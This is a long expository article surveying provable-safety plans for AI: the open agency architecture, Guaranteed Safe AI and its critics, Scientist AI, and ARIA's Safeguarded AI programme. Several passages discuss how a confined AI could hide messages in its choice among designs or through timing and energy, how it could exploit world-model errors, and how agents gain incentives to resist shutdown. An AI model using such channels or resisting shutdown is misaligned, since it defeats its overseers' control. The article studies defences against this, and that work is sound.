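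He hoped to base the conditions on boundaries. A person's boundary separates the person from the environment but lets through the usual kinds of influence, such as sight and conversation. It resembles a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and the outside passes. A violation is an influence that bypasses the usual channels, such as a bullet or an engineered virus. Conditions of this kind could protect people from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

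Persuasion is harder to handle because words reach people through a permitted channel. Dalrymple concedes that the definition might allow familiar advertising techniques, which he considers harmful enough already, and suggests that superhuman systems might have to be barred from communicating with people at all. A commenter on his 2023 list raised an extreme case where AI-generated persuasion makes everyone effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify this outcome without first specifying human values. Dalrymple replied that the AI searching for policies would submit only proofs about them, never arguments about what people should value. He expected the model's uncertainty about human behaviour to steer the search away from propaganda, but acknowledged that someone could remove that uncertainty and misuse the system.

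If the conditions are too strict, no policy passes and everyone can see the problem. Dalrymple thinks the most likely failure is an AI system that does nothing. He thinks people could specify some ambitious tasks without causing this failure, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or damaging buildings, but he admits that these tasks might not end the acute risk period. The easiest tasks to specify may therefore be too modest for the plan's purpose. Forgetting a condition is more dangerous than making the conditions too strict, because the error is caught only if an elicitor or a reviewer notices it.

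The **model-checking feasibility hypothesis** is that a verifier can prove useful bounds on what a trained policy will do. Kolly and Segerie point out that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. However, local robustness is much easier to prove than a bound on the effects of a long series of actions in a changing world. Verification of policies trained by reinforcement learning had worked only in simple environments.

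One commenter on the 2023 list doubted that it could work even in principle. A realistic model has far too many states to check one by one, so a verifier must either skip some or group them, and the result then depends on how good the grouping is. Dalrymple replied that grouping can be sound. If a pump's chance of failure varies between 1 and 3 per cent within a group of states, the verifier can use that whole range in its calculation. The resulting bound may be too loose, as with interval propagation, in which case the policy stays in its box. He did not expect existing methods to scale well, and hoped that powerful AI would find more efficient kinds of proof. His promise that failure would be harmless is most convincing here, because people would only be left without the proof they need.

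The **time-bounded optimisation thesis** is that developers can train capable policies that have no reason to act beyond a deadline. As *The shutdown problem* explains, many goals give an agent a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can achieve more if it keeps running. Dalrymple would build in a timer rather than a switch. Nothing that happened after the deadline would improve the policy's score, and in Kolly and Segerie's version the score turns negative if the policy fails to stop. They suggest a deadline of about a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. Dalrymple has mentioned days for the top-level policy, although his 2022 draft allowed decades. The length matters because people who can replace a policy every week have many more chances to correct a mistake.

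Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this assumption, but a timer removes only one incentive. A policy could still do something irreversible before the deadline. If another agent offered the policy help today in exchange for resources next year, the policy would have a reason to seize those resources now. A proof could rule out such behaviour only if the model included it and the specification prohibited it.

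Even a harmless failure could set the participating companies back. Kolly and Segerie estimate that the major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. If the companies found after that year that the proofs were infeasible, any developer that had not joined the pause would have gained a year on them.

### The strawberry theorem

A commenter on the 2022 draft restated its central idea as a theorem about strawberries. The example comes from Yudkowsky's minimal test of alignment, in which an AI system has to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, on a plate without any other major effect on the world. This requires biotechnology that people don't have, so only a very capable system could do it.

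People would first build a model with several levels, from quantum chemistry at the bottom to strawberries and plates at the top. They would interpret it as a credal set *C* that they hope contains something close to reality. The theorem about a policy π would then be that, for every P in *C*,

P<sub>π</sub>(two such strawberries are on the plate and nothing else of importance changes) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small number. An untrusted AI system could search for both the policy and the proof. Suppose that it proposed a policy that made the strawberries and also secretly built a weapon. The hope is that at least one model in *C* would reveal the weapon as a high-level effect, so the policy would fail the worst-case check. But *C* must not contain every conceivable model. The random motion of molecules could in theory ruin any plan, and no policy could succeed against the worst motion that physics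 permits.

The commenter thought most of the difficulty was in finding a set that satisfied both requirements. If such sets exist, one should be able to build a toy example in which only mild, limited policies pass. Dalrymple apparently agreed and had put such a demonstration on his list.

The commenter also raised two difficulties they called obvious. First, finding a policy that satisfies the theorem may be essentially the same task as building and aligning an AGI, so the plan could require the dangerous system it was supposed to make safe. Second, an AI system capable of finding the policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem. Suppose one in a million of the policies that satisfy the theorem exploits an error in the model. A random search would almost never select such a policy, but a capable system with harmful aims could look for one deliberately.

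Dalrymple's main response is to confine the system that does the search. Engineers would formally verify the software environment in which it runs, control physical access to the computers and limit the complexity of the plans it can output. The system might still hide messages in the irrelevant details of a design. If 1,024 designs meet the specification equally well, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. A specification that only one design can meet would remove this channel, but Dalrymple notes that most real problems have many solutions. He suggests limiting the channel to perhaps 2 bits a day, using statistical methods whose details he had not worked out. These measures would make it harder for the system to act outside its confined environment, but they would not help if an accepted policy exploited an error in the model, because people would deploy that policy themselves.

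### The cost and the roadmap

Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects, but according to Kolly and Segerie, he believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They give no budget. To support the model's feasibility, they point out that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and that AI could help extract the necessary knowledge from about two million scientific papers. However, a model used for safety proofs has to include every mechanism through which an AI system could do serious harm, while a flight simulator only has to seem realistic to a player.

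One commenter on their explanation found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider. He also doubted that anyone could use the OAA to build and run a provably safe robot factory, which he considered a minimum for useful AI. He was partly concerned that the plan seemed to require a proof about all the software on the computers involved. The comparison with the collider also leaves out the drawbacks of delay. Kolly and Segerie list a high alignment tax among their main criticisms, and think the plan could begin only when AI was already close to AGI, leaving little time to complete it.

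Their explanation includes a roadmap, largely written by Dalrymple, with four stages:

1. By the third quarter of 2023, researchers would complete small projects, including a toy version of the system in the video game *Super Mario* and then a model of an electricity grid.
2. In the fourth quarter of 2023, AI companies would start their own projects.
3. In late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, the companies would formally agree to invest more in the OAA.
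4. By 2029, an international consortium would be building it.

One of the two authors reviewed the plan's progress about two years later. Dalrymple had won more support and money than expected, but most of the first stage remained undone. A large team of mathematicians was working on the modelling language, but there was no *Super Mario* prototype, and the reviewer called the lack of prototypes his main reason for not recommending such plans more strongly to policymakers. Another reader, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for six months, could not work out what the prototype was supposed to be. The commenter who doubted the robot factory thought that researchers should have built small prototypes before improving the mathematics, and expected those prototypes to fail. This criticism is persuasive, because researchers could have used a toy world to test with little effort whether worst-case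 checking leaves any useful policies.

In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, proposed a more modest starting point. They divided a simplified OAA into nine projects and suggested trying it on decisions such as participatory budgeting, in which residents help allocate public money. The possible decisions are easy to formalise. For a set of proposals *X* and a budget *b*, a decision assigns each proposal *i* an amount *f*(*i*) ≥ 0, with the amounts totalling at most *b*. A panel of experts would predict the effects of each decision, and their predictions would serve as the world model. Residents would say what they cared about, and a solver would look for a fair bargain. Such a trial could show whether the methods for eliciting preferences and bargaining work, but it would give little evidence about proofs for powerful AI.

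Turan and colleagues warned that formalising and verifying everything might slow AI development considerably. They thought this would probably be good if every major developer accepted the delay, since it would leave more time for safety work. Otherwise, some might decide that the alignment tax was too high and choose a faster, riskier approach.

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to his original draft calling it largely outdated. He had replaced it with Safeguarded AI, the thesis for the research programme he directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He no longer uses "OAA" as a proper name, but still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

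## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework and its critics

Guaranteed Safe AI (GS AI) is a framework that covers the OAA and several similar plans. At the UK's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Dalrymple, Tegmark, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, found that their research agendas had a lot in common. The four published the framework with 13 co-authors in May 2024. Unlike the OAA, it doesn't prescribe how developers should build an AI system. The AI can be an opaque neural network as long as a verifier can check the system or what it produces. Critics have mostly attacked the claim that such checks can guarantee anything about the physical world.

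### The definition and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and should overapproximate those effects where feasible. The specification must express which risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier must supply a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

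Without a world model, a verifier can only prove claims about a system's inputs and outputs. For example, it can prove that a drug pump delivers at most 40 units, but not that the patient will survive. The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
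| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against their own models | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some human concepts | Fuzzing based on the system's outputs |
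| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that an AI assembles from parts audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
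| 9 | | | A guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough to read |

The three scales are independent, and designers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of a robot's sensors and a looser one of the people around it. But a strong component cannot make up for a weak one. A level 10 proof relative to a level 1 simulator would be a perfect proof about a neural network's predictions, and those predictions might be wrong.

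Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are well understood. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program, or that machine learning could infer it from data. Human behaviour is especially hard to model. They doubt that a model of it could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing what people might do without assigning probabilities. A model for a self-driving car could assume that a pedestrian might step anywhere within reach in the next two seconds, and the verifier would check every possibility. The car would be safe, but it might hardly move in a crowded street.

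### Three kinds of guarantee

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answered its critics within a year. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. A yes-or-no proof shows that something always or never happens, for example that two parts of a machine never run at the same time. A sound bound shows that a probability is no higher than some limit, for example that a part has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. The true probability may be far below that limit.

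A proof of convergence shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran long enough. If a system fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a tester who simulates it 1,000 times has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 10,000 runs, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Statisticians can calculate these chances when the runs are independent. But many methods for complicated models derive each sample from the one before and can stay in one region of possibilities for a long time, and a proof that they will eventually visit every region doesn't show how much they have missed so far.

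Convergence counts as a guarantee under the paper's definition, although the paper's scale puts it at levels 6 and 7, below the levels classed as strong. The word "guaranteed" therefore covers some fairly weak assurances. Ammann uses this range to answer Andrew Dickson, who complained in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that advocates promise failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Dickson would have found rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable. His complaint fits Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals for provable safety better than it fits the GS AI definition, under which a bound of 1 per cent would qualify.

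### A correct proof with a false premise

Suppose that a controller keeps a chemical tank near its target temperature, and let x be the difference from the target in degrees. Each minute the controller removes a tenth of the difference, while the weather and other disturbances add an amount w:

x → 0.9x + w.

According to the world model, w always lies between −1 and 1. The specification requires x to stay between −10 and 10. If |x| ≤ 10, then one minute later

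|0.9x + w| ≤ 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

By induction, a tank that starts in this range stays in it forever. The proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the limit, including the worst one an attacker could choose. It also works for any starting temperature in the range, so nobody needs to measure x exactly.

Now suppose a heatwave raises the real disturbance to 1.5. A tank at x = 10 moves to 10.5 and violates the specification. If the disturbance stays at 1.5, even a tank that starts at its target leaves the range after 11 minutes, and x then approaches 15. A proof checker would still accept the proof because every step follows from the model, even though the model's premise that |w| ≤ 1 is false.

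Designers can protect against such errors by making the world model a sound overapproximation, which allows for more than they expect. A model with |w| ≤ 2 covers the heatwave even if nobody predicted a disturbance of exactly 1.5. But this weakens the guarantee. If disturbances can be as large as W, the smallest range the controller can guarantee is |x| ≤ 10W, which is now 20 degrees. To restore the 10-degree guarantee, the designers need a controller that removes a fifth of the difference each minute (0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10), which will probably use more energy. If such a controller isn't practical, the verifier will reject a tank that might have run safely for years.

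Another protection is runtime monitoring, which checks the model's assumptions while the system runs. A monitor can calculate each disturbance by subtracting 0.9 times the old x from the new x. If x rises from 4 to 5.1, the disturbance was 5.1 − 3.6 = 1.5. The tank is still well within its range, but the model is wrong, so the monitor switches to a simpler backup controller. If the backup stops production and halves the difference each minute, it can keep the tank in range for any disturbance up to 5, because 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10.

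The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to recover. At x = 10, the heatwave pushes the tank out of range before the monitor can react. But if the main controller runs only while |x| ≤ 5.5, a sudden disturbance of 5 leaves x at no more than 0.9 × 5.5 + 5 = 9.95, and the backup can take over. Ammann describes a general design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture. Its verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the next step or two, not that the main controller is safe in the long run, so the main controller can be an AI system that nobody understands.

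The backup also relies on a model, and it fails if the disturbance reaches 8. Monitoring also works only if there is a warning before the harm is done. A tank drifting out of range provides a warning, but an AI system releasing a virus might not. Some systems also need a carefully designed backup. For example, switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

Software engineers have begun to use similar methods for AI agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that check agents against formal rules with a delay of milliseconds per rule, and others that warn of a violation tens of seconds before it happens. It lists three unsolved problems: translating ordinary language into formal rules, reducing the resources verification requires, and scaling up the methods.

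### The model is not the world

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI systems act in a physical world that nobody can describe completely. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to prove that its landing software was free of certain bugs, but nobody had proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore only reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

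He also doubts that anyone could collect the data that a precise model needs. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being precise. Like the tank proof, it can leave most quantities open as long as it limits the dangerous ones. She cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained in a simulation. The bat's soft rubber was hard to simulate, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still learned to beat most people. This example supports her claim that useful models can leave out detail, but it doesn't show that such models can be sound. Nobody had certified a limit on the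 springs' error, and a model that is good enough to win most games may still omit a rare and dangerous event. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe, since errors also arise in observation, planning, execution and updating.

The dispute is clearest in the case of DNA synthesis machines, which could make dangerous viruses. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a DNA sequence safe would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

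Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation than the whole-body simulation that Dickson claims a guarantee requires. A virus has to enter a cell to infect a person, so a verifier could model how each protein that the sequence encodes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair would let the virus in, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because it overapproximates the danger. This answers Dickson's claim, but it covers only one way of causing harm. Dickson also mentions sequences inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools, and a toxin can kill without entering a cell. Scientists would also need sound models of protein interactions.

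Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to judge which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list, and the proof would establish that the machine can make only the sequences on it. This is much more feasible, but it relies on the board's biological judgement, which has not been proven correct. The harder version that the critics attack does appear in the GS AI paper, whose examples include an AI "bioengineering agent" that verifies whether a sequence's risk remains below a set limit.

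Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for such plans must be predictable enough for an adequate world model.

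The point about assumptions is correct and is a real advantage, because other people can find and correct a false premise such as |w| ≤ 1. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. An attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might submit. The AI could also make its predictions with an opaque network, which would not help anyone who wants a readable model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) outlines a way to narrow this gap, in which an agent learns to predict its surroundings while building a symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites experiments that measured how far the two differ, but it is a proposal for future research.

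Overapproximation therefore answers the objection where scientists understand a system well enough to set trustworthy limits. Ammann accepts much the same boundary. She recommends GS AI for power grids, supply chains and research processes, and considers it unsuitable for chaotic systems, chatbots, and problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

The framework doesn't require anyone to verify the neural network itself. The verifier can instead check each plan or program that the network produces. This answers one of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that a network with a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification tools, a point Ammann largely accepts.

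### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson's example is a chatbot that must never spread misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and the developer cannot know where a user will post an answer. The GS AI paper considers forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then developers would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could instead measure something that normally accompanies harm, but this measure becomes unreliable when a capable AI system optimises to keep it low, because the system may find ways to do so while the harm continues.

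Like Dalrymple on the OAA, Ammann answers that people need to specify only what a system must avoid, and that AI tools can search a draft specification for gaps. She adds that other safety methods face the same difficulty, often with less explicit rules. She also suggests that the black-box simplex architecture does not need a complete definition of safety, because the verifier checks only whether the backup could recover.

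This last answer is less helpful than it appears, because the verifier still needs the 10-degree limit to determine whether the backup could recover the tank. For a chatbot, someone would have to define an equivalent limit. The other answers work best for systems with an agreed definition of failure. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an ordered set of rules for familiar situations and a smaller core of rules that a backup system maintains in all others. Hatfield-Dodds's harder test case is to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research on dangerous organisms.

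Some objections concern what is possible even in theory. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a comment that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because this would require a perfect measure of one's own uncertainty. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits, and reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Such results rule out a fast method for every case, but a particular system might still be verifiable. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro responds to a related argument about undecidable programs. He says engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This addresses the difficulty of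 computing a proof but not Dietterich's objection, because good design cannot reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

### How long a guarantee lasts

Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to be approximate and to hold only for short periods. A calculation from the GS AI paper supports this. If the world model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99 per cent over 100 steps, 90 per cent over 1,000 and 37 per cent over 10,000. The tank's proof lasts forever only because the limit on disturbances never changes in the model.

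Short guarantees can still be useful if developers renew them, as in the OAA's time-limited policies. Dalrymple and colleagues would switch a system to a safe mode at the end of each period unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes each proof easier but leaves less time to find the next one. The black-box simplex architecture uses the same idea with periods of one or two steps.

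This reply works for tasks where harm appears quickly and a backup can prevent it, such as controlling a tank or a car. It doesn't work for decisions with delayed effects. A system that approves a new drug or the design of a dam may finish its task in a day, but the proof has to cover what happens over decades. Renewing the system's permission every week wouldn't undo a bad design that people had already built.

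### Effects hidden in approved outputs

Dalrymple recognised in his work on the OAA that an AI system could hide messages in its choice among acceptable designs, unless only one design was acceptable. Ammann builds on this by requiring proof that the solution is correct and proof that it is the only one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it can communicate at most one bit per request.

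The reasoning is sound, but few useful tasks have a unique solution, as Dalrymple acknowledged. Designers could create uniqueness, for instance by numbering all possible bridge designs and accepting only the first that meets the specification. But then the AI would have to prove that every earlier design fails, which could be much harder than designing the bridge. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would allow such proofs, and she gives no estimate. Her weaker alternative, like Dalrymple's, is to limit the information in the AI's choice.

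Another commenter pointed out that an AI system could also communicate through its response time or energy use. The limit also applies to each request separately, so 1,000 requests could carry 1,000 bits, and nobody knows how many bits a highly capable system would need to manipulate a person. Uniqueness proofs therefore work for some mathematical and programming tasks if engineers also control the timing and energy channels, but they aren't a general defence.

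### Whether other methods deserve the effort

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but he declined to co-author the GS AI paper because he thought it was too enthusiastic about proofs and too dismissive of other approaches. He expects explicit software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Some advocates would restrict AI to tools that solve problems without acting on their own. He thinks this restriction would not last, because anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

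Omohundro responds that developers would not need to replace neural networks. A language model could do any computation, as long as it submitted a proof with each solution for a gatekeeper to check. Developers would still be at a competitive disadvantage, however. Another critic considered the requirement "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every dangerous use of AI. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to reduce the extra work by reusing models and specifications across many systems.

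Dickson also worries about timing. He grants that AI will help with proofs, but he expects major help with models and specifications to come only from superhuman AI, when it would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find its errors, much as they already help programmers, while human experts keep control of the result. Progress since then supports her view on proofs and programming, which Dickson had largely conceded. It is still unclear whether AI can also produce sound models of complicated physical systems.

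In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when they argue that GS AI is feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. The criticism is largely justified. Ammann says that GS AI is meant to contain systems that may be able to manipulate people, copy themselves to other computers or improve themselves. But the uses she considers suitable are comparatively narrow, such as managing a power grid or replacing faulty software. She argues that many narrow applications together could protect the infrastructure that a dangerous AI system or its users might attack. This is plausible and enough to support her conclusion that GS AI deserves serious investment, but it doesn't show that developers could use a general-purpose AI system safely for most of what their customers want.

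An advantage of proofs over tests is that rivals who distrust each other can check them independently. Dickson doubts that this works for physical machines. A buyer could check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but would not know whether their machine matched the proof or had been secretly modified. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that link the proof to a particular device, and these require tamper-resistant hardware.

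### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build such hardware. In their plan, simple components such as sensors, memory and processors each come with a proof based on the laws of physics, and engineers combine them into larger systems whose proofs rely on those of the parts. The devices would also detect physical tampering and erase their secret keys. The physical level matters because attackers have exploited hardware to break into systems whose software had been verified. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring rows. A proof about the software alone would not cover this, since such a proof assumes that memory keeps what the program stored.

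Omohundro argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to have flaws, and that powerful AI will find them. Past security failures make this a persuasive reason to verify important infrastructure. But the proofs may not be achievable, and they cover only the attacks that the designers have modelled.

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggested a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it, as a small test of the physical part of the plan. Hatfield-Dodds bet Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the GS AI paper, $10,000 against $1,000 that no such lock would be made. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has verified a design and manufactured at least three copies. Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or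 about 9 per cent. He later put his chance below 10 per cent because no relevant project combining software and physical devices had started in the previous six months. His estimate is better evidence of how little work had begun on the physical side than of whether such a lock is possible.

The digital side has moved faster. In a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. He called this a toy example. The result shows that his plan to turn what a network has learned into verified software can work for an algorithm people already know how to write. He also wants governments to ban AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as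 they ban the sale of drugs without them.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a larger achievement, in which a formal methods specialist directed AI agents that proved a theorem from 1990 in a form a computer could check. In a few weeks of evenings and weekends, he also submitted a related chip design for manufacture. This is one expert's account of his own project, and he doesn't claim that others could repeat it. Such a proof also covers only the chip's design, so ruling out manufacturing defects or an attack like Rowhammer would require a further argument.

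Security researchers have become interested in more modest uses of formal verification. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and suggests that AI could make it practical for infrastructure that was previously too expensive to verify. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) also supports this work, but warns that proving a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification matches the world.

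### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, would calculate the probability of harm instead of proving that harm cannot occur. It would learn theories about the world and use them to make predictions, without pursuing goals of its own. It could screen another AI system's actions and block any that were too risky.

Let T be a theory and D the data collected so far. Bayes' rule assigns each theory a posterior probability P(T | D), which is higher for theories that predicted the data well. The estimated risk of an action is then the average over all theories:

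P(harm | action, D) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(T | D) × P(harm | action, T).

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90, 9.5 and 0.5 per cent and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1, 20 and 60 per cent, respectively. The weighted average risk is about 2.3 per cent, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the action. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 20 per cent.

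A more cautious gatekeeper uses the worst prediction of any theory that is still plausible. A result in probability theory helps to decide which theories those are. If the true theory started with a probability of *p*, then for any δ between 0 and 1 there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that its posterior probability never falls below δ*p*, however much data arrives. Suppose that *p* is at least 10 per cent and δ is 10 per cent. If the gatekeeper keeps every theory with a posterior probability of at least 1 per cent, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the true theory is among them. Its bound is then 20 per cent, and it blocks the action. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it would have to keep every theory above 0.1 per cent, and the bound would rise to 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues derived bounds of this kind in 2024. They resemble the worst-case check with credal sets in Dalrymple's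 OAA, but here the data help to determine which theories count.

The bound fails if the list does not include the true theory or one that makes nearly the same predictions. People also have to define harm. Nobody can calculate exact posterior probabilities for a realistic number of theories, so Bengio would approximate them with generative flow networks, neural networks that learn to generate each theory with roughly its posterior probability. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the correct answer as the networks become larger and train for longer. This is a convergence guarantee, so at any given time the gatekeeper's estimate might be too low because the network has overlooked a plausible theory that predicts harm. They suggest requiring theories that people can read, so that experts could notice some of these omissions. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit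 organisation, to develop Scientist AI.

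## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. It is the largest funded attempt to build the kind of system that the GS AI framework describes. Dalrymple designed it in 2024 and hoped it would eventually persuade AI developers around the world to run their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. Since then, ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained AI models, and Dalrymple has stepped down as director. His successor's more modest first goal is to prove that important software is secure.

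### The plan of 2024

Developers usually test a new AI model by asking it a finite set of questions and estimating how often its answers are unsafe. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, proposed a stronger condition. Let *I* be an infinite set of plausible starting conditions for the place where the system will work. Developers may deploy the system only if, for every *C* in *I*,

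P(unsafe outcome | AI system, *C*) ≤ *p*,

where *p* is a limit that people have agreed on. For a power grid, the gatekeeper workflow would establish this condition in four steps:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification. People review every change, and Dalrymple would limit these AI models to roughly human ability.
2. A training loop turns a powerful AI model into a neural network that controls the grid and is easy to verify.
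3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the network meets the specification. The models in this step and the previous one could be far more capable than people, because nobody has to trust them.
4. A formally verified proof checker examines the proof certificate. If it accepts the certificate, the operators can deploy the network.

Each gatekeeper needs a model of only the parts of the world that matter to one task, so the plan is less demanding than the OAA.

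Dalrymple's sample specification limits the harm that an AI controller adds. The controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose power cuts injure people on 50 days in 10,000 when the grid has no AI controller. A controller that prevented all these injuries but injured other people on 2 days in 10,000 would fail. It would pass a specification that compared the total number of days with injuries. Choosing between these two rules is an ethical decision that verification cannot settle.

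The thesis divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was supposed to answer a common objection.

| Area | Planned result | Objection | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it and renamed it "tooling" |
| Machine learning | A controller that has proven safety bounds and outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Training such a system would not be economically competitive | Cancelled it in 2025 |
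| Applications | An organisation that uses a gatekeeper in its daily operations | The economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | Redirected it to cybersecurity in 2026 |

Dalrymple wanted researchers to publish the scaffolding as open-source software but keep the machine-learning work secret, because he thought its results would also make AI much easier to misuse.

His larger aim was an international agreement to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that such an agreement could be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party would gain by abandoning it alone. This required the safe route to end the period of acute danger in less than 15 years and to provide more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they gave the programme an explicit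 limit on how large an alignment tax the world might accept.

### Theory and early applications

ARIA presented the programme publicly on 11 April 2024, as reported in The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). ARIA funded theory first, and by August 2026 the project list on its *Safeguarded AI* site contained 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. The closed projects include work by Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism influenced the OAA. Together the teams are supposed to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications and proof certificates.

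Nine teams began work on applications in 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One set out to use PRISM, a tool that analyses models of random behaviour, to calculate guarantees for AI that manages business processes. The other, SAGEflex, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain's grid will have to coordinate. Many small AI controllers could learn to coordinate these devices together, but grid operators have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. The team planned to write safety specifications and a graded series of test problems, and to build software for comparing controllers.

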